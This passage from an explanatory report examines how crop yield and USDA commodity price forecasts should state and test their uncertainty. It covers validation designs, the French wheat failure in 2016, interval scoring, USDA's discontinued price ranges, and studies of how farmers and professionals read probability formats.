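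Random tests also hide differences between places. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) reports that in sub-Saharan Africa, R-squared was 0.22 to 0.38 higher in random tests than in tests that withheld an entire country. This difference matters for using a model in a country without yield records, but it matters less for forecasting next season in a country already in the training data.

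Random tests do not always understate forecast errors. Asif and colleagues also tested models on wheat yields from 36 Punjab districts over 13 seasons, and the random and withheld-season tests gave nearly the same errors. Differences between districts explained 85 percent of the variation in yield, and seasons only 7 percent. Most of the models were also too simple to learn a season's effect from neighboring districts. XGBoost could do so to some extent, and its error was 7 percent higher when whole seasons were withheld.

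### Predicting a gap and predicting the future

Withholding one year at a time still leaves the years before and after it in the training data. A forward test is stricter because the forecaster fits the model only to the years before the test year, then moves ahead a year and repeats. Asif and colleagues ran both tests on a cleaner national table, with official wheat and maize yields for 1990 to 2024. The last column below adds how often a 90 percent range based on the leave-one-year-out errors should contain the actual yield in the forward test, assuming bell-shaped errors centered on zero.

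| Model | Typical error, one year left out (t/ha) | Typical error, forward (t/ha) | Forward coverage of a "90 percent" range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend | 0.292 | 0.339 | 84% |
| XGBoost with the year as an input | 0.237 | 0.318 | 78% |
| Random forest with the year as an input | 0.202 | 0.336 | 68% |

The forest looks much better than the trend line when it fills a gap between known years. It loses that advantage in the forward test, partly because it can't predict yields above the highest in its training data. Some of the difference also arises because the early forward tests had few years of training data and the forward tests covered only 1998 to 2024.

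Forward tests imitate real forecasting most closely, but they leave fewer seasons for testing. If a ministry has 30 years of data and needs 15 to fit the first model, it has 15 left to test. If 14 of those 15 yields fall within the range, the true coverage could be anywhere from 68 percent to nearly 100. It makes sense to report both tests, because a large gap between them, like the forest's, is a sign that the model depends on data from later seasons.

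*Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield* (2025), a study of German crops, describes a persistent lack of independent tests across time or under extreme conditions.

### Choosing a model on the years that test it

Even a careful leave-one-year-out test overstates a model's accuracy if the forecaster also uses it to pick the model. Dinh and Aires showed this with 19 years of coffee yields from a district in Vietnam and 22 years of maize yields from 96 French departments. For coffee, the possible inputs were temperature and rainfall in each of 19 months, 38 in total. There are more than 500,000 ways to choose five of them, and with only 19 yields to match, some combinations will fit every withheld year by luck.

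Their remedy is a nested test, which leaves out two years at a time:

1. Set aside one year for the final test.
2. Set aside a second year, fit every candidate model to the rest, and record how well each predicts the second year.
3. Repeat with every other year as the second one, and choose the model with the lowest average error.
4. Measure that model's error on the year from step 1, which played no part in the choice.
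5. Start again with a different final test year, until every year has had its turn.

With 19 seasons this takes 342 fits per candidate, which is no burden for a linear regression.

Models with more inputs kept scoring better on the ordinary test. In the nested test, the coffee model's error fell as inputs were added, up to three, and then rose. For French maize, the three-input models picked with the ordinary test had true errors of 10 to 18 percent in many departments, while those picked with the nested test often had errors below 10 percent. Neural networks did worse than linear regression.

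Choosing the model with the smallest past error can make the typical error look smaller than it is, which makes the range too narrow. If the error looks a third smaller, a 90 percent range holds only about 73 percent of yields. Conformal methods have the same problem. The jackknife+ guarantee applies only if the forecaster repeats the whole choice of model each time a year is left out, which people easily forget when they chose the inputs long before.

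The test design also affects how well the chosen model performs. In *Model evaluation strategy impacts the interpretation and performance of machine learning models* (2023), Sweet, Müller and colleagues grouped records with similar conditions and withheld one group at a time while tuning their yield models. The models then performed better on unseen years and regions.

### Harvests that went wrong

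Readers need a range most in a bad year. *In-season performance of European Union wheat forecasts during extreme impacts* examined 440 forecasts that the MARS system issued for 25 countries between 1993 and 2013, covering the years of lowest, middle and highest yield in each country. By July, errors were below about 2 percent in the middle years, but forecasts were still about 10 percent too high in the lowest years and about 8 percent too low in the highest.

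In five of the years, extreme weather hit several countries at once. June forecasts, made about a month before harvest, understated the losses in those countries by 10 to 78 percent. Forecasts were better for dry countries such as Spain, where they warned of drought losses about two months ahead, because the crop model simulates water shortage well. Heavy rain late in the season was harder to account for.

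France's 2016 wheat harvest is the worst case on record. Just before harvest, forecasters expected 7.23 tonnes per hectare, close to the five-year average (Ben-Ari, Boé and colleagues, 2018, *Causes and implications of the unforeseen 2016 extreme yield loss*). The yield was 5.4 tonnes, the lowest since 1986 (Ben-Ari, 2020, *Climate Extremes and Their Implications for Impact and Risk Assessment*). Up to 2015, the final MARS forecasts for French wheat had missed by an average of 0.22 tonnes. If the errors were normally distributed, a 90 percent range would extend about 0.45 tonnes either side of the forecast. The 2016 yield was 1.83 tonnes below the forecast, about four times that distance.

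The 2016 French wheat loss followed a very warm late autumn and an extremely wet, dark spring. In *The extreme 2016 wheat yield failure in France*, Nóia Júnior, Deswarte and colleagues (2023) used field trials at eight research stations to attribute 31 percent of the loss to low sunlight, 26 percent to waterlogged soil that starved roots of oxygen, 19 percent to rain damage to the flowers and 21 percent to fungal diseases. Most crop models account only for drought and heat.

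Ben-Ari and colleagues fitted a model to the years before 2016, and it put the odds of a loss of more than 15 percent in 2016 at 35 times their usual level. But they had chosen its weather variables using data that included 2016, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have given a useful probability in advance. Their two models also gave a 71 percent chance of losing more than 15 percent and only a 46 percent chance of losing more than 10, which is impossible because any loss above 15 percent is also above 10. These problems show how hard it is to estimate the chance of another disaster from only a handful of past ones.

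### Whether to report bad years separately

It is unfair to judge ranges by the bad years alone. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that even the best possible forecaster will look incompetent if people judge forecasts only by extreme outcomes. Some of what makes a year extreme is bad luck that nobody could have foreseen.

When yields and forecasts follow bell curves, a well-calibrated forecast that has a correlation of $r$ with the final yield captures on average only $r^2$ of a season's departure from normal. With a correlation of 0.8, it understates the loss in a bad year by 36 percent. With a correlation of 0.47, it understates the loss by 78 percent, the worst figure in the European study. The June forecasts may therefore have been about as good as the June evidence allowed. The 2016 forecast for France is harder to excuse, because just before harvest it missed by far more than past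 errors suggested it would.

In the worst tenth of seasons, a perfectly calibrated 90 percent range holds only about 76 percent of yields if the correlation between forecast and actual yields is 0.8, and about 60 percent if it is 0.5. An agency that publishes coverage for its worst years should print these benchmarks beside it, or readers will think a sound method is broken.

A fairer test sorts seasons by what the forecaster knew at the time. If soil moisture on 1 July was among the driest fifth on record, the range should still hold 90 percent of yields, whatever the later weather. Again there are few seasons to check, because thirty years contain only six such Julys. Even if the range held the yield in all six, that would be consistent with a true coverage as low as 54 percent. The agency should therefore publish the count, "six of six", rather than a percentage.

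*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) adapts conformal ranges to rare events. In tests on river flow, its ranges held as often as stated even at very high levels, such as 99.9 percent, where ordinary conformal ranges fell short. To extend a range beyond the largest recorded error, a forecaster has to assume something about the shape of the error distribution's tail. Twenty harvests are too few to check that assumption, since a one-in-fifty-year failure is missing from about two out of three 20-year records.

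### Seasons that stop resembling the past

All these calculations assume that the coming season resembles the recorded ones. When it doesn't, coverage can drop at once. In *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026), 90 percent conformal ranges for student intake at Vietnamese universities contained 89.3 percent of outcomes in 2024, but ranges with the same settings contained 74.6 percent in 2025, after the admission rules changed. Intake, like a harvest, is observed once a year, so the forecaster could detect the drop only after that year's ranges had failed.

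For crops, the changes are usually slower. Suppose US corn yields stopped rising and a forecaster kept extending the old trend of 1.9 bushels a year. After five years, the forecast would be about 9.5 bushels too high. The range of 16 bushels either side of the forecast would then contain about three quarters of yields, and nearly all the others would fall below it.

Variability can change too. French and German wheat yields have become much more erratic since 2000, according to the European wheat study. If forecast errors grow by 20 percent, a range that used to contain 90 percent of outcomes will contain only 83 percent, and 20 seasons of testing would probably not reveal the drop. Ben-Ari and colleagues estimate that the chance of a December as warm as the one before the 2016 harvest has risen from about 2 percent in the 1950s to about 6 percent now. They estimate it would reach about 12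 percent by the end of the century even with strong cuts in emissions, though they expect little change in spring rain. A very long record therefore provides more seasons for testing a range, but the older seasons may not reflect current conditions.

### Scoring width and misses together

Counting hits ignores both the width of a range and the size of a miss. The interval score, which the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery described in 2007, combines them. For a range from $l$ to $u$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$ and a final yield $y$, it is

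$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

A lower score is better. For a 90 percent range, $2/\alpha$ is 20, so each bushel by which the actual yield falls outside the range adds as much to the score as 20 bushels of width.

The three hypothetical forecasters introduced at the start each gave 90 percent ranges for US corn yields from 2016 to 2025. The yield fell outside Forecaster B's range once, in 2019, by 0.9 bushels. It fell outside Forecaster C's range four times, by 1.2, 3.9, 0.3 and 2.2 bushels.

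| Forecaster | Total width over ten seasons | Bushels outside | Penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 to 250 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 150.0 |
| B: last year ± 8 | 160 | 0.9 | 18 | 17.8 |
| C: last year ± 5 | 100 | 7.6 | 152 | 25.2 |

The narrow forecaster scores worse than the wider one, and both score much better than A. The factor of 20 makes the score favor honest ranges. Moving both ends out by a bushel adds 2 penalty points every season but removes 20 in each season when the yield still falls outside the range, so widening improves the score until misses are down to about one in ten.

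On a short record, though, the wrong forecaster can still get the better score. From 2020 to 2024, C averaged 11.2 and B averaged 16, so anyone comparing them on those five calm seasons would have chosen C, just before its miss in 2025. One disastrous season can also dominate the average. For the French range of 0.45 tonnes either side, the score would be 0.9 in a season without a miss and about 28 in 2016.

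Scoring forecasts only on bad years rewards whoever always predicts disaster. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) describes, for weather forecasts, another way to emphasize the outcomes that matter most. Applied to bad harvests, it keeps every season in the test but gives more weight to part of the scale, such as the probabilities the forecaster gave to yields below 1.5 tonnes. A false alarm in a good year then still counts against the forecaster. The same weighting works for checks of calibration.

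### What each camp can claim

USDA issued every forecast in its error record before the harvest, so, unlike in a hindcast, later data couldn't influence the forecasts and nobody could choose the model after seeing the results. If USDA's ranges assume a bell curve, as they appear to, a 90 percent range built from 20 seasons has about a 5 percent chance of covering less than 80 percent of outcomes, against 7 percent for the conformal range, so the assumption helps little at this level. It matters more at 99 percent, where conformal methods have too few errors to rank, but that is also where it is most likely to be wrong. Even for estimates of a zone's average yield, Li, Irgau and colleagues found that textbook intervals contained the true value markedly less often than intervals of similar length from repeated resampling.

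Supporters of conformal correction can claim 90 percent on average if the seasons are exchangeable, but not for one ministry's range or for droughts.

Those who prefer statistical and Bayesian models say that these models give wider ranges in seasons that are harder to forecast and narrower ranges in easier ones. This is plausible, but 20 years of data can barely test it. If ten seasons had narrow ranges and ten had wide ones, and the yield fell within the range nine times in each group, the true coverage for each group could still be anywhere from 55 percent up. The interval score is a better test, because a model that narrows its ranges in the right seasons should score better than a fixed range of the same average width.

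County-level results from machine learning models are evidence about next season only if the forecaster withheld whole seasons from training. In that case, the forecaster should report the number of seasons alongside the number of counties.

A short record also makes it hard to check forecasts given as chances or categories. If an agency gives a 25 percent chance of a bad harvest in each of eight seasons, the expected number of bad harvests is two, but any number from zero to four would be unsurprising.

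## What happened when USDA published price ranges

From 1977 to April 2019, USDA published its monthly forecasts of season-average farm prices as ranges. USDA Economic Research Service's *Scope/Coverage of Data* defines the season-average price as the national average that farmers receive for a crop over a 12-month marketing year. The price ranges show what happened when an official forecaster issued ranges for four decades without stating a probability, but they can't show how often a yield range would contain the actual yield.

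### How analysts set the ranges

USDA issued its first corn price range in May, before the harvest, and updated it monthly until October of the following year, shortly before the final figure came out. In September 2002, for example, it forecast a price of $2.35 to $2.75 per bushel. Analysts set the ranges by judgment. *Quantile Regression Estimates of Confidence Intervals for WASDE Price Forecasts* (Isengildina-Massa, Irwin and Good, 2010) cites a survey in which one analyst explained that they chose a midpoint by comparing supply with expected use, then added the same amount on each side.

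USDA seems to have set the width partly by habit. Adjemian, Bruno and Robe report in *Forward-Looking USDA Price Forecasts* that the first corn range of the season was exactly 40 cents wide every year from 1989 to 2006. By June 2018 the range was a dollar wide, from $3.40 to $4.40 (USDA 2018).

In a small survey in August 2000, Isengildina, Irwin and Good asked the analysts who made the ranges how often they expected the final price to fall inside them (*USDA Interval Forecasts of Corn and Soybean Prices*, 2003). Three gave full answers for corn and four for soybeans. Their average confidence was roughly 80 percent before harvest and 90 percent after it. The analysts disagreed about how likely the ranges were to contain the final price, and for some months one answered 65 percent and another 95.

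### How often the price fell inside

The main evaluation, *Evaluation of USDA Interval Forecasts of Corn and Soybean Prices* (2004), covered the 22 marketing years from 1980/81 to 2001/02. Depending on the forecast month, the ranges contained the final price 36 to 82 percent of the time for corn and 59 to 89 percent for soybeans. The 2010 paper by Isengildina-Massa and colleagues extended the record to 2006/07. These are some of its results, with widths and errors in cents per bushel:

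| Forecast month | Corn: width | Corn: average error | Corn: hit rate | Soybeans: width | Soybeans: average error | Soybeans: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May before harvest | 39 | 32 | 37% | 127 | 71 | 52% |
| August before harvest | 38 | 23 | 56% | 119 | 48 | 81% |
| November | 36 | 14 | 74% | 90 | 37 | 70% |
| January | 30 | 9 | 85% | 68 | 23 | 78% |
| May after harvest | 10 | 4 | 70% | 0 | 7 | 26% |
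| August after harvest | 1 | 2 | 44% | 0 | 2 | 63% |

The May corn ranges contained the final price in 10 of 27 seasons. If the ranges truly had 80 percent coverage, a result that poor would occur in fewer than one in 500,000 27-season records, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The share of ranges containing the final price doubled between May and November because the average corn error fell by more than half while the range narrowed by only 3 cents.

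The low hit rates late in the season have a different cause. By the May after harvest, analysts had reduced the soybean range to a single number, several months before the price was final. Misses in May averaged only 9 or 10 cents on a price of about $5.90, which few farmers would have noticed, but they lower the hit rate as much as a 70-cent miss a year earlier.

Adjemian, Bruno and Robe examined 358 corn price forecasts from 1995/96 to 2014/15. The final price fell outside the forecast range 31 percent of the time overall, and 40 to 60 percent of the time early in the cycle. This is not a fully separate confirmation of the earlier results, because the study periods overlap and the 358 forecasts come from only 20 seasons.

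Prices finished above the range more often than below it, but the pattern was persistent only for soybeans. *Empirical Confidence Intervals for WASDE Forecasts of Corn, Soybean, and Wheat Prices* (Isengildina-Massa, Irwin and Good, 2009) found that soybean prices finished above the ranges published before harvest twice as often as below them. The average miss was 71 cents above the range and 28 cents below it. A likely reason is that prices climb steeply when stocks are nearly gone but fall more gradually when there is a surplus. A symmetric range can't allow for this. In *Accuracy and Asymmetry of Corn, Soybean and Wheat Interval Forecasts* (Isengildina-Massa, Sharp and colleagues, 2010), some soybean ranges failed the ordinary test but passed tests that allow for uneven misses.

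### Overconfidence or a deliberate choice

The obvious explanation for the narrow ranges is overconfidence. People asked for ranges they are 90 percent sure of usually make them much too narrow, even in their own line of work. In one study that Isengildina and colleagues cite, business managers' ranges on a job-related quiz contained the correct answer only 42 to 61 percent of the time. USDA's pre-harvest corn price ranges would have had to be up to 2.4 times as wide to match the analysts' stated confidence.

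The 2003 paper also proposed a kinder explanation, that analysts knowingly accepted more misses because a very wide range tells readers little. To test it, Isengildina and colleagues used a score that the psychologists Yaniv and Foster had developed from experiments with students:

$$L=\frac{|t-m|}{g}+\alpha\ln g$$

Here $t$ is the final price, $m$ the midpoint, $g$ the width and $\alpha$ the weight that readers give to narrowness. A lower score is better. In the experiments $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 1.2, and the 2003 paper set it at 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the price ends 30 cents from the midpoint. A 40-cent range misses the price but scores 30/40 + ln 40, or 4.44, which is better than the 4.91 for a dollar-wide range that contains it.

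USDA's published ranges scored better than ranges widened to contain 95 percent of prices, and at least as well as ranges widened to match the analysts' stated confidence. Isengildina and colleagues concluded that the forecasts might be "rationally inaccurate", but warned that students may not want the same things from a forecast as grain traders do.

The score almost guarantees this result, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Averaged over many seasons, $L$ is lowest when the width equals the average error divided by $\alpha$. If errors are bell-shaped, that range contains only about 31 percent of outcomes when $\alpha$ is 1, and about half when $\alpha$ is 0.6. A range calibrated to 80 or 95 percent will therefore score worse than a much narrower one, whatever the forecaster intended.

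The interval score from the previous section reverses the ranking. If errors in the May corn forecasts are bell-shaped and the nominal level is 80 percent, USDA's 39-cent range would score about 200 on average, and a calibrated range, about a dollar wide, would score 140.

What the analysts said and did is better evidence. They expected the price to fall inside their ranges about 80 percent of the time, which favors overconfidence over a deliberate choice of ranges that would often miss. But another analyst declined to give a figure, arguing that a range would have to be huge to deserve even 66 percent confidence. This analyst evidently knew the ranges were narrow and helped publish them anyway.

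Habit may explain more about the ranges than either theory does. USDA published a 40-cent range every spring for 17 years, which does not look like a fresh judgment of each season's uncertainty. The 2003 paper found no significant correlation between the width of a range and the size of the error. Before harvest, corn ranges were narrower than soybean ranges as a percentage of price (17 against 19 percent), although corn's average error was larger (10.5 against 8.8 percent). A general preference for narrow ranges would not explain that difference.

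The survey drew too few replies to settle whether analysts were overconfident or knew their published ranges were too narrow. A direct test would have been to ask each analyst for a private 80 percent range and compare it with the published one. If the private range was just as narrow, the analyst was overconfident and could learn from the record of misses. If it was much wider, the analyst already knew the published range was too narrow, and the remedy was to print the probability with the range.

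### Ranges from past errors

Researchers proposed keeping USDA's midpoint and replacing the judgmental width with one calculated from past errors. The 2009 report by Isengildina-Massa and colleagues tested five ways of doing this, with targets of 80 percent coverage before harvest and 90 percent after. To keep every test out of sample, they used the errors from 1980/81 to 1994/95 to set the ranges for 1995/96, then added one season of errors at a time to set the ranges for each following year through 2006/07.

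The simplest method, the histogram, takes the ends of the range directly from the ranked past errors. Kernel density estimation replaces each error with a small smooth curve centered on it and adds the curves, so the range can extend beyond the past errors. Another method fits a logistic curve to the errors, which resembles a bell curve with fatter tails. Quantile regression estimates each end of the range from the number of months left in the forecasting cycle. It uses the errors from all months at once, which helps when each month has only 15 of them.

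The 2009 report and a later journal article, Isengildina-Massa, Irwin and colleagues (2011), in *Empirical confidence intervals for USDA commodity price forecasts*, give somewhat different hit rates. These are averages over corn, soybeans and wheat:

| Method | 2009, before harvest | 2009, after harvest | 2011, before harvest | 2011, after harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
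| Kernel density | 82% | 95% | 77% | 92% |
| Logistic curve | 76% | 92% | 73% | 90% |
| Quantile regression | 71–72% | 95% | 73% | 91% |
| Histogram | 71% | 89% | 66% | 84% |

All of these are large improvements on the 46 percent coverage of USDA's own pre-harvest corn and wheat ranges over the longer period from 1980/81. The ranking of the methods is much less certain, because the test had only 12 seasons, and ten hits in 12 would fit a true coverage anywhere from 52 to 98 percent. Adding crops and months helps less than it seems, because they share the same seasons. *Empirical Confidence Intervals for WASDE Forecasts of Corn, Soybean and Wheat Prices* (Isengildina, Irwin and Good, 2006), an earlier version of the work, favored the logistic curve.

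In the 2006 version of the histogram, a "90 percent" range based on 15 seasons should hold only about 75 percent of prices. The range left out the largest error on each side, so it contained 13 of the 15 past errors. But a new error has only a 12 in 16 chance of falling between the second-lowest and second-highest of 15 past errors, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction.

### Ranges from option prices

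Past errors give the same percentage width in calm and turbulent years. Adjemian, Bruno and Robe instead used the prices of options on corn futures, which rise when traders expect larger price swings. Their method works like this:

1. On the day before a USDA report, collect the futures prices for the marketing year and the volatility implied by the options.
2. Simulate 100,000 possible sets of monthly prices.
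3. Adjust them by how far farmers' cash prices differed from the futures market's predictions in past years.
4. Average the months, weighting each by the share of the crop that farmers usually sell in it.
5. Center the result on the midpoint of USDA's range.

In out-of-sample tests on the 358 forecasts, the 95 percent ranges contained the final price 92 percent of the time, the 90 percent ranges 87 percent, and the 67 percent ranges 69 percent.

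The final price also fell inside USDA's own ranges 69 percent of the time, so a label of "about two chances in three" would have been right on average but wrong in most months. According to the option model, the chance that the price would end inside USDA's range averaged 35 percent in June before harvest, 83 percent in January and 31 percent the following September.

Adjemian and colleagues argue that using options improves on using past errors alone. As part of their evidence, they report that a range from the lowest past error to the highest, which they call a 100 percent range, missed 9.5 percent of the time. But that is close to the miss rate of about 9 percent expected from the ranking argument with 14 to 34 past errors. The option model's "100 percent" range missed less than 1 percent of the time, but it spanned the extremes of 100,000 simulations. A fair comparison would set both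 methods to the same coverage and compare the widths of their ranges.

The case for using option prices is stronger in years like 2007/08, when corn prices were volatile. Eleven of USDA's ranges missed the final price of $4.20 that year. The range spanning all past errors missed it four times, sometimes by a wide margin, and the option model's widest range never missed it. These results cover only one season, chosen as an illustration. *Incorporating Uncertainty into USDA Commodity Price Forecasts* (Adjemian, Bruno and Robe, 2019) later extended the out-of-sample test to 21 years and found that using past errors alone, which requires little data, gave significant improvements. Adding option prices provided useful information at some points in the cycle.

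### The change to single prices

USDA adopted none of these repairs. In April 2019 it announced that it would drop price ranges "in favor of single price points for all crops and livestock", starting with the May report. It gave no reason in the announcement, *Upcoming Changes to the May 2019 World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2019), or in its log of report changes, *Historical Changes & Revisions*. USDA had already put off similar changes a year earlier, according to Ingwersen's Reuters article *USDA to adjust format of monthly supply/demand report* (2019). In May 2019 USDA forecast a corn price of $3.30 with no range. It still published single prices in May 2026, when it forecast a corn price of $4.40, according to RFD News' *USDA Outlook Points To Tighter Crop and Livestock Supplies in May WASDE*.

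Critics objected that USDA had removed the price ranges instead of fixing them. Adjemian and colleagues point out that a single price has very little chance of being exactly right. Virginia Tech's *How Precise and Efficient are USDA Price Forecasts?* says the main fault of the old ranges was that they had no confidence level. Researchers had already shown USDA how to supply one.

The best argument for dropping the ranges is that hardly anyone used them as ranges. Analysts usually reduced them to midpoints, and the last report to include them, in April 2019, did the same in places. News Dakota's *USDA WASDE Lowers Corn Use, Soybean Imports* (2019) relays its corn price as "unchanged at a midpoint of $3.55". These unlabeled ranges could also falsely reassure a farmer who took the low end as a floor, since they contained the price 37 percent of the time in May and 85 percent in January.

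But this argument applies only to bad ranges. USDA already published probabilities based on past errors for its production forecasts and could have done the same for prices. If percentage errors are still as large as they were from 1980/81 to 2006/07 and follow a bell curve, the 80 percent range for the May 2026 corn price forecast is $3.46 to $5.34, about 94 cents either side of the forecast.

Some readers still want a high and a low price. In August 2026, Farm Futures' *You can do better than USDA’s average grain price* gave its own corn range of $1.80 to $6.44 around an average of $4.12. The high and low represent extreme combinations of supply and demand and have no probabilities attached, so farmers again have to guess how likely they are.

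### What carries over to yields

The hit rates for price ranges do not apply to yield ranges, because a season-average price depends on exports, fuel demand and harvests abroad as well as on the US crop. The uneven pattern of misses does not apply directly either. A drought that pushes the price above its range pushes the yield below its own, so a yield forecaster should check the low side most carefully. The option method has no direct equivalent for yield, because corn options reflect uncertainty about price, and yield is only one source of that uncertainty.

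Past errors can also be used to correct the ranges around yield forecasts. Quantile regression across months could be particularly useful to a ministry with 15 seasons of monthly yield forecasts, provided it doesn't treat the months as additional seasons.

Yield forecasters can also narrow a range to a single number too early, as the Nebraska-led group did at Beatrice in August 2026. They can guard against this by comparing the width of each month's range with that month's past errors before publishing. For USDA's corn prices, this check would have shown that the May range extended less than 20 cents either side of its midpoint, while the midpoint was typically off by 32 cents.

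## How readers understand ranges and which formats help

USDA published price ranges for four decades, and readers often used only the midpoint. People who prefer a single number see this as typical and argue that ranges confuse most readers and that forecasters lose trust when they admit doubt. Supporters of ranges reply that people make better decisions when they know how large the error may be.

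When a forecast gives only a single number, readers still have to guess its error because they don't have the forecaster's estimate. In 2006, most public weather forecasts in the United States gave little or no information about uncertainty, and people had developed their own informal ways of judging it, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006).

Researchers have mostly tested formats on weather, climate and greenhouse-gas figures, so applying their results to crop yields takes some judgment.

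### Six formats and 64 professionals

Milne, Glendining and colleagues (2015), in *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, ran a formal trial with people who use such figures at work. They started with a computer model that had calculated UK farm emissions many times with varying inputs, giving a spread of possible values. They then showed that spread on six posters to 64 professionals. The formats were:

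- words from a fixed scale, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent
- the probability of a stated result, such as emissions below a threshold
- 95 percent ranges
- histograms
- box plots, with a box around the middle half of the values and lines reaching to the ends of the 95 percent range
- shaded arrays, which are bars that are darkest where the value is most likely to be

Participants visited the posters in random order and answered questions about four tasks, such as judging whether methane emissions had fallen since 1990. Here are their opinions on the amount of information, averaged over the four tasks, and their final vote:

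| Format | Too little | Enough | Too much | Liked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 71% | 27% | 2% | 10% |
| Probabilities | 34% | 51% | 15% | 6% |
| 95 percent ranges | 16% | 64% | 20% | 11% |
| Histograms | 26% | 59% | 15% | 9% |
| Box plots | 14% | 72% | 14% | 47% |
| Shaded arrays | 43% | 56% | 1% | 17% |

Box plots did best largely because 64 percent of the participants were researchers, who already knew them. People who had stopped studying mathematics at about 16 were divided, and many needed some time to understand the box plots. Fewer than one participant in ten worked in government, so the results for policymakers are based on six people at most.

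The ranking changed when Milne and colleagues asked whether a particular conclusion was clear from each poster. Shaded arrays did best at showing which country had the most uncertain estimate, and the 95 percent ranges did worst. Probabilities and box plots did best for comparing how certain two emissions reductions were, with more than 70 percent of people finding the answer clear.

These are still opinions, because Milne and colleagues asked people whether a statement was clear and never scored their reading of a poster. They didn't want the workshop to feel like an exam. A person who confidently misread a poster would have counted as a success. Some people did misread the histograms, taking a taller one to mean larger emissions when its height showed how closely the values were bunched.

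The trial also suggests that ranges suit some tasks better than others. When people had to compare emissions with a threshold, 17 said the 95 percent range gave too little information, compared with seven or eight for each of the other tasks. This is probably because a range doesn't give the chance of crossing the threshold. But when the probability was stated for the same task, 18 people said it was too little information and 19 said it was too much.

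Most participants (72 percent) wanted more than one format. They generally chose words or shaded arrays for farmers, though they were guessing what farmers would understand.

### People prefer what they already know

A survey of European organizations shows why preferences are a poor guide. In *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe*, Taylor, Dessai and Bruine de Bruin (2015) showed seven charts of seasonal forecasts to 50 people from sectors including farming, water, energy and health, and calculated a preference score out of 5 for each chart.

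Maps and fan charts (which shade several ranges around a central line) scored 3.9, and error bars scored 3.7. Bars giving the chances of below-average, average and above-average conditions came last at 3.0, even though many weather services use those three categories. People liked each type of chart more if they used it at work, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.76. People who were less comfortable with statistics liked error bars less.

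Everyone saw the charts in the same order, which may have affected the scores. The sample was also highly educated and already interested in climate forecasts, yet current users rated seasonal forecasts 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness and only 2.8 for ease of understanding. The two ratings were almost unrelated, so a reader who calls a forecast useful may not have understood it.

One result relevant to USDA's method is that most users of seasonal and longer forecasts received no record of how well earlier forecasts had matched the weather, and nearly half of those users wanted one. *Scaling Insights* (2025), by PxD (Precision Development), which sends farming advice to mobile phones, reports on focus groups and phone surveys with farmers in India for a 2024 pilot. The farmers also wanted openness about past accuracy, along with short messages and precise dates for the start of the monsoon. A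 precise date with a record of past errors is much like USDA's point forecast with its error table.

### Chances sent to millions of Indian farmers

The next year's messages gave the forecast as probabilities. In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted local forecasts of the monsoon's start to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The timing matters because seedlings may die if a farmer sows after the first rain and a long dry spell follows.

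In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) argue for forecasts that give probabilities. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that early rain is a false start to the monsoon. A family that depends entirely on its crop may wait, while one with a steady outside income may plant. A message saying only that the true start is not expected within two weeks can't serve both. Aitken and colleagues proved that accurate probabilities lead to better outcomes than a yes-or-no message derived from them.

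The proof assumes that farmers understand the probabilities, which is the point in dispute. Aitken and colleagues accept that farmers' understanding varies with the wording and that forecasters have to test it.

They also note that some readers will take any stated chance at face value, so forecasters should account for what readers can already see. In one region, the historical record alone gave a 9 percent chance that the monsoon would start in the week after 26 June. But if the rains had not started by then, the chance was 42 percent. A farmer who could see dry fields but trusted the 9 percent figure would have been worse off for reading the forecast.

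PxD tested several wordings before sending the messages. According to its *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026), farmers preferred shorter messages, familiar terms such as "continuous rainy season", and a phrase such as "high chance" next to the number. They also understood "20%, meaning 20 in 100" better than a percentage alone. This is the most relevant wording test for farmers, but PxD gives no sample sizes or scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

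In phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar after the messages went out, 31 to 52 percent of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, mainly the timing of sowing and land preparation. The surveys covered only places that received the messages, so they can't show how many farmers would have changed their plans anyway. They also don't show that farmers understood the chances, because a farmer who took "high chance" to mean "certain" would also have started preparing the land.

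A randomized study in the state of Odisha may answer part of this. The national ministry sent its texts to farmers in all the blocks (administrative areas) studied, and the state government added voice calls in 57 randomly chosen blocks but not in the other 61, according to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. Interviewers surveyed 1,007 farmers in the blocks with calls and 1,051 in the others. Harigaya's (2025) registration, *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, lists understanding of probability among the outcomes but contains no results. The comparison will measure what voice calls add, but it can't show whether chances work better than a plain date, because no group received a plain date.

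An earlier trial in about 250 villages in Telangana showed that forecasts can change large decisions. Farmers who had expected a shorter season than the forecast predicted spent 34 percent more before harvest than similar farmers without the forecast, according to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025). But the trial compared farmers with and without a forecast, so it is little help in choosing a format.

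### Experiments on decisions and trust

Laboratory studies come closer to settling the dispute because researchers can give similar people different formats and score their decisions. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) ran three experiments in which participants played the manager of a road maintenance company. Participants decided whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only the forecast low temperature, and others also saw its uncertainty.

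People who saw uncertainty estimates made better decisions. They salted roads more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't, and they trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act on them, and uncertainty estimates reduced that reluctance. Advice on whether to salt didn't improve decisions by itself, but combining it with uncertainty estimates gave the best results.

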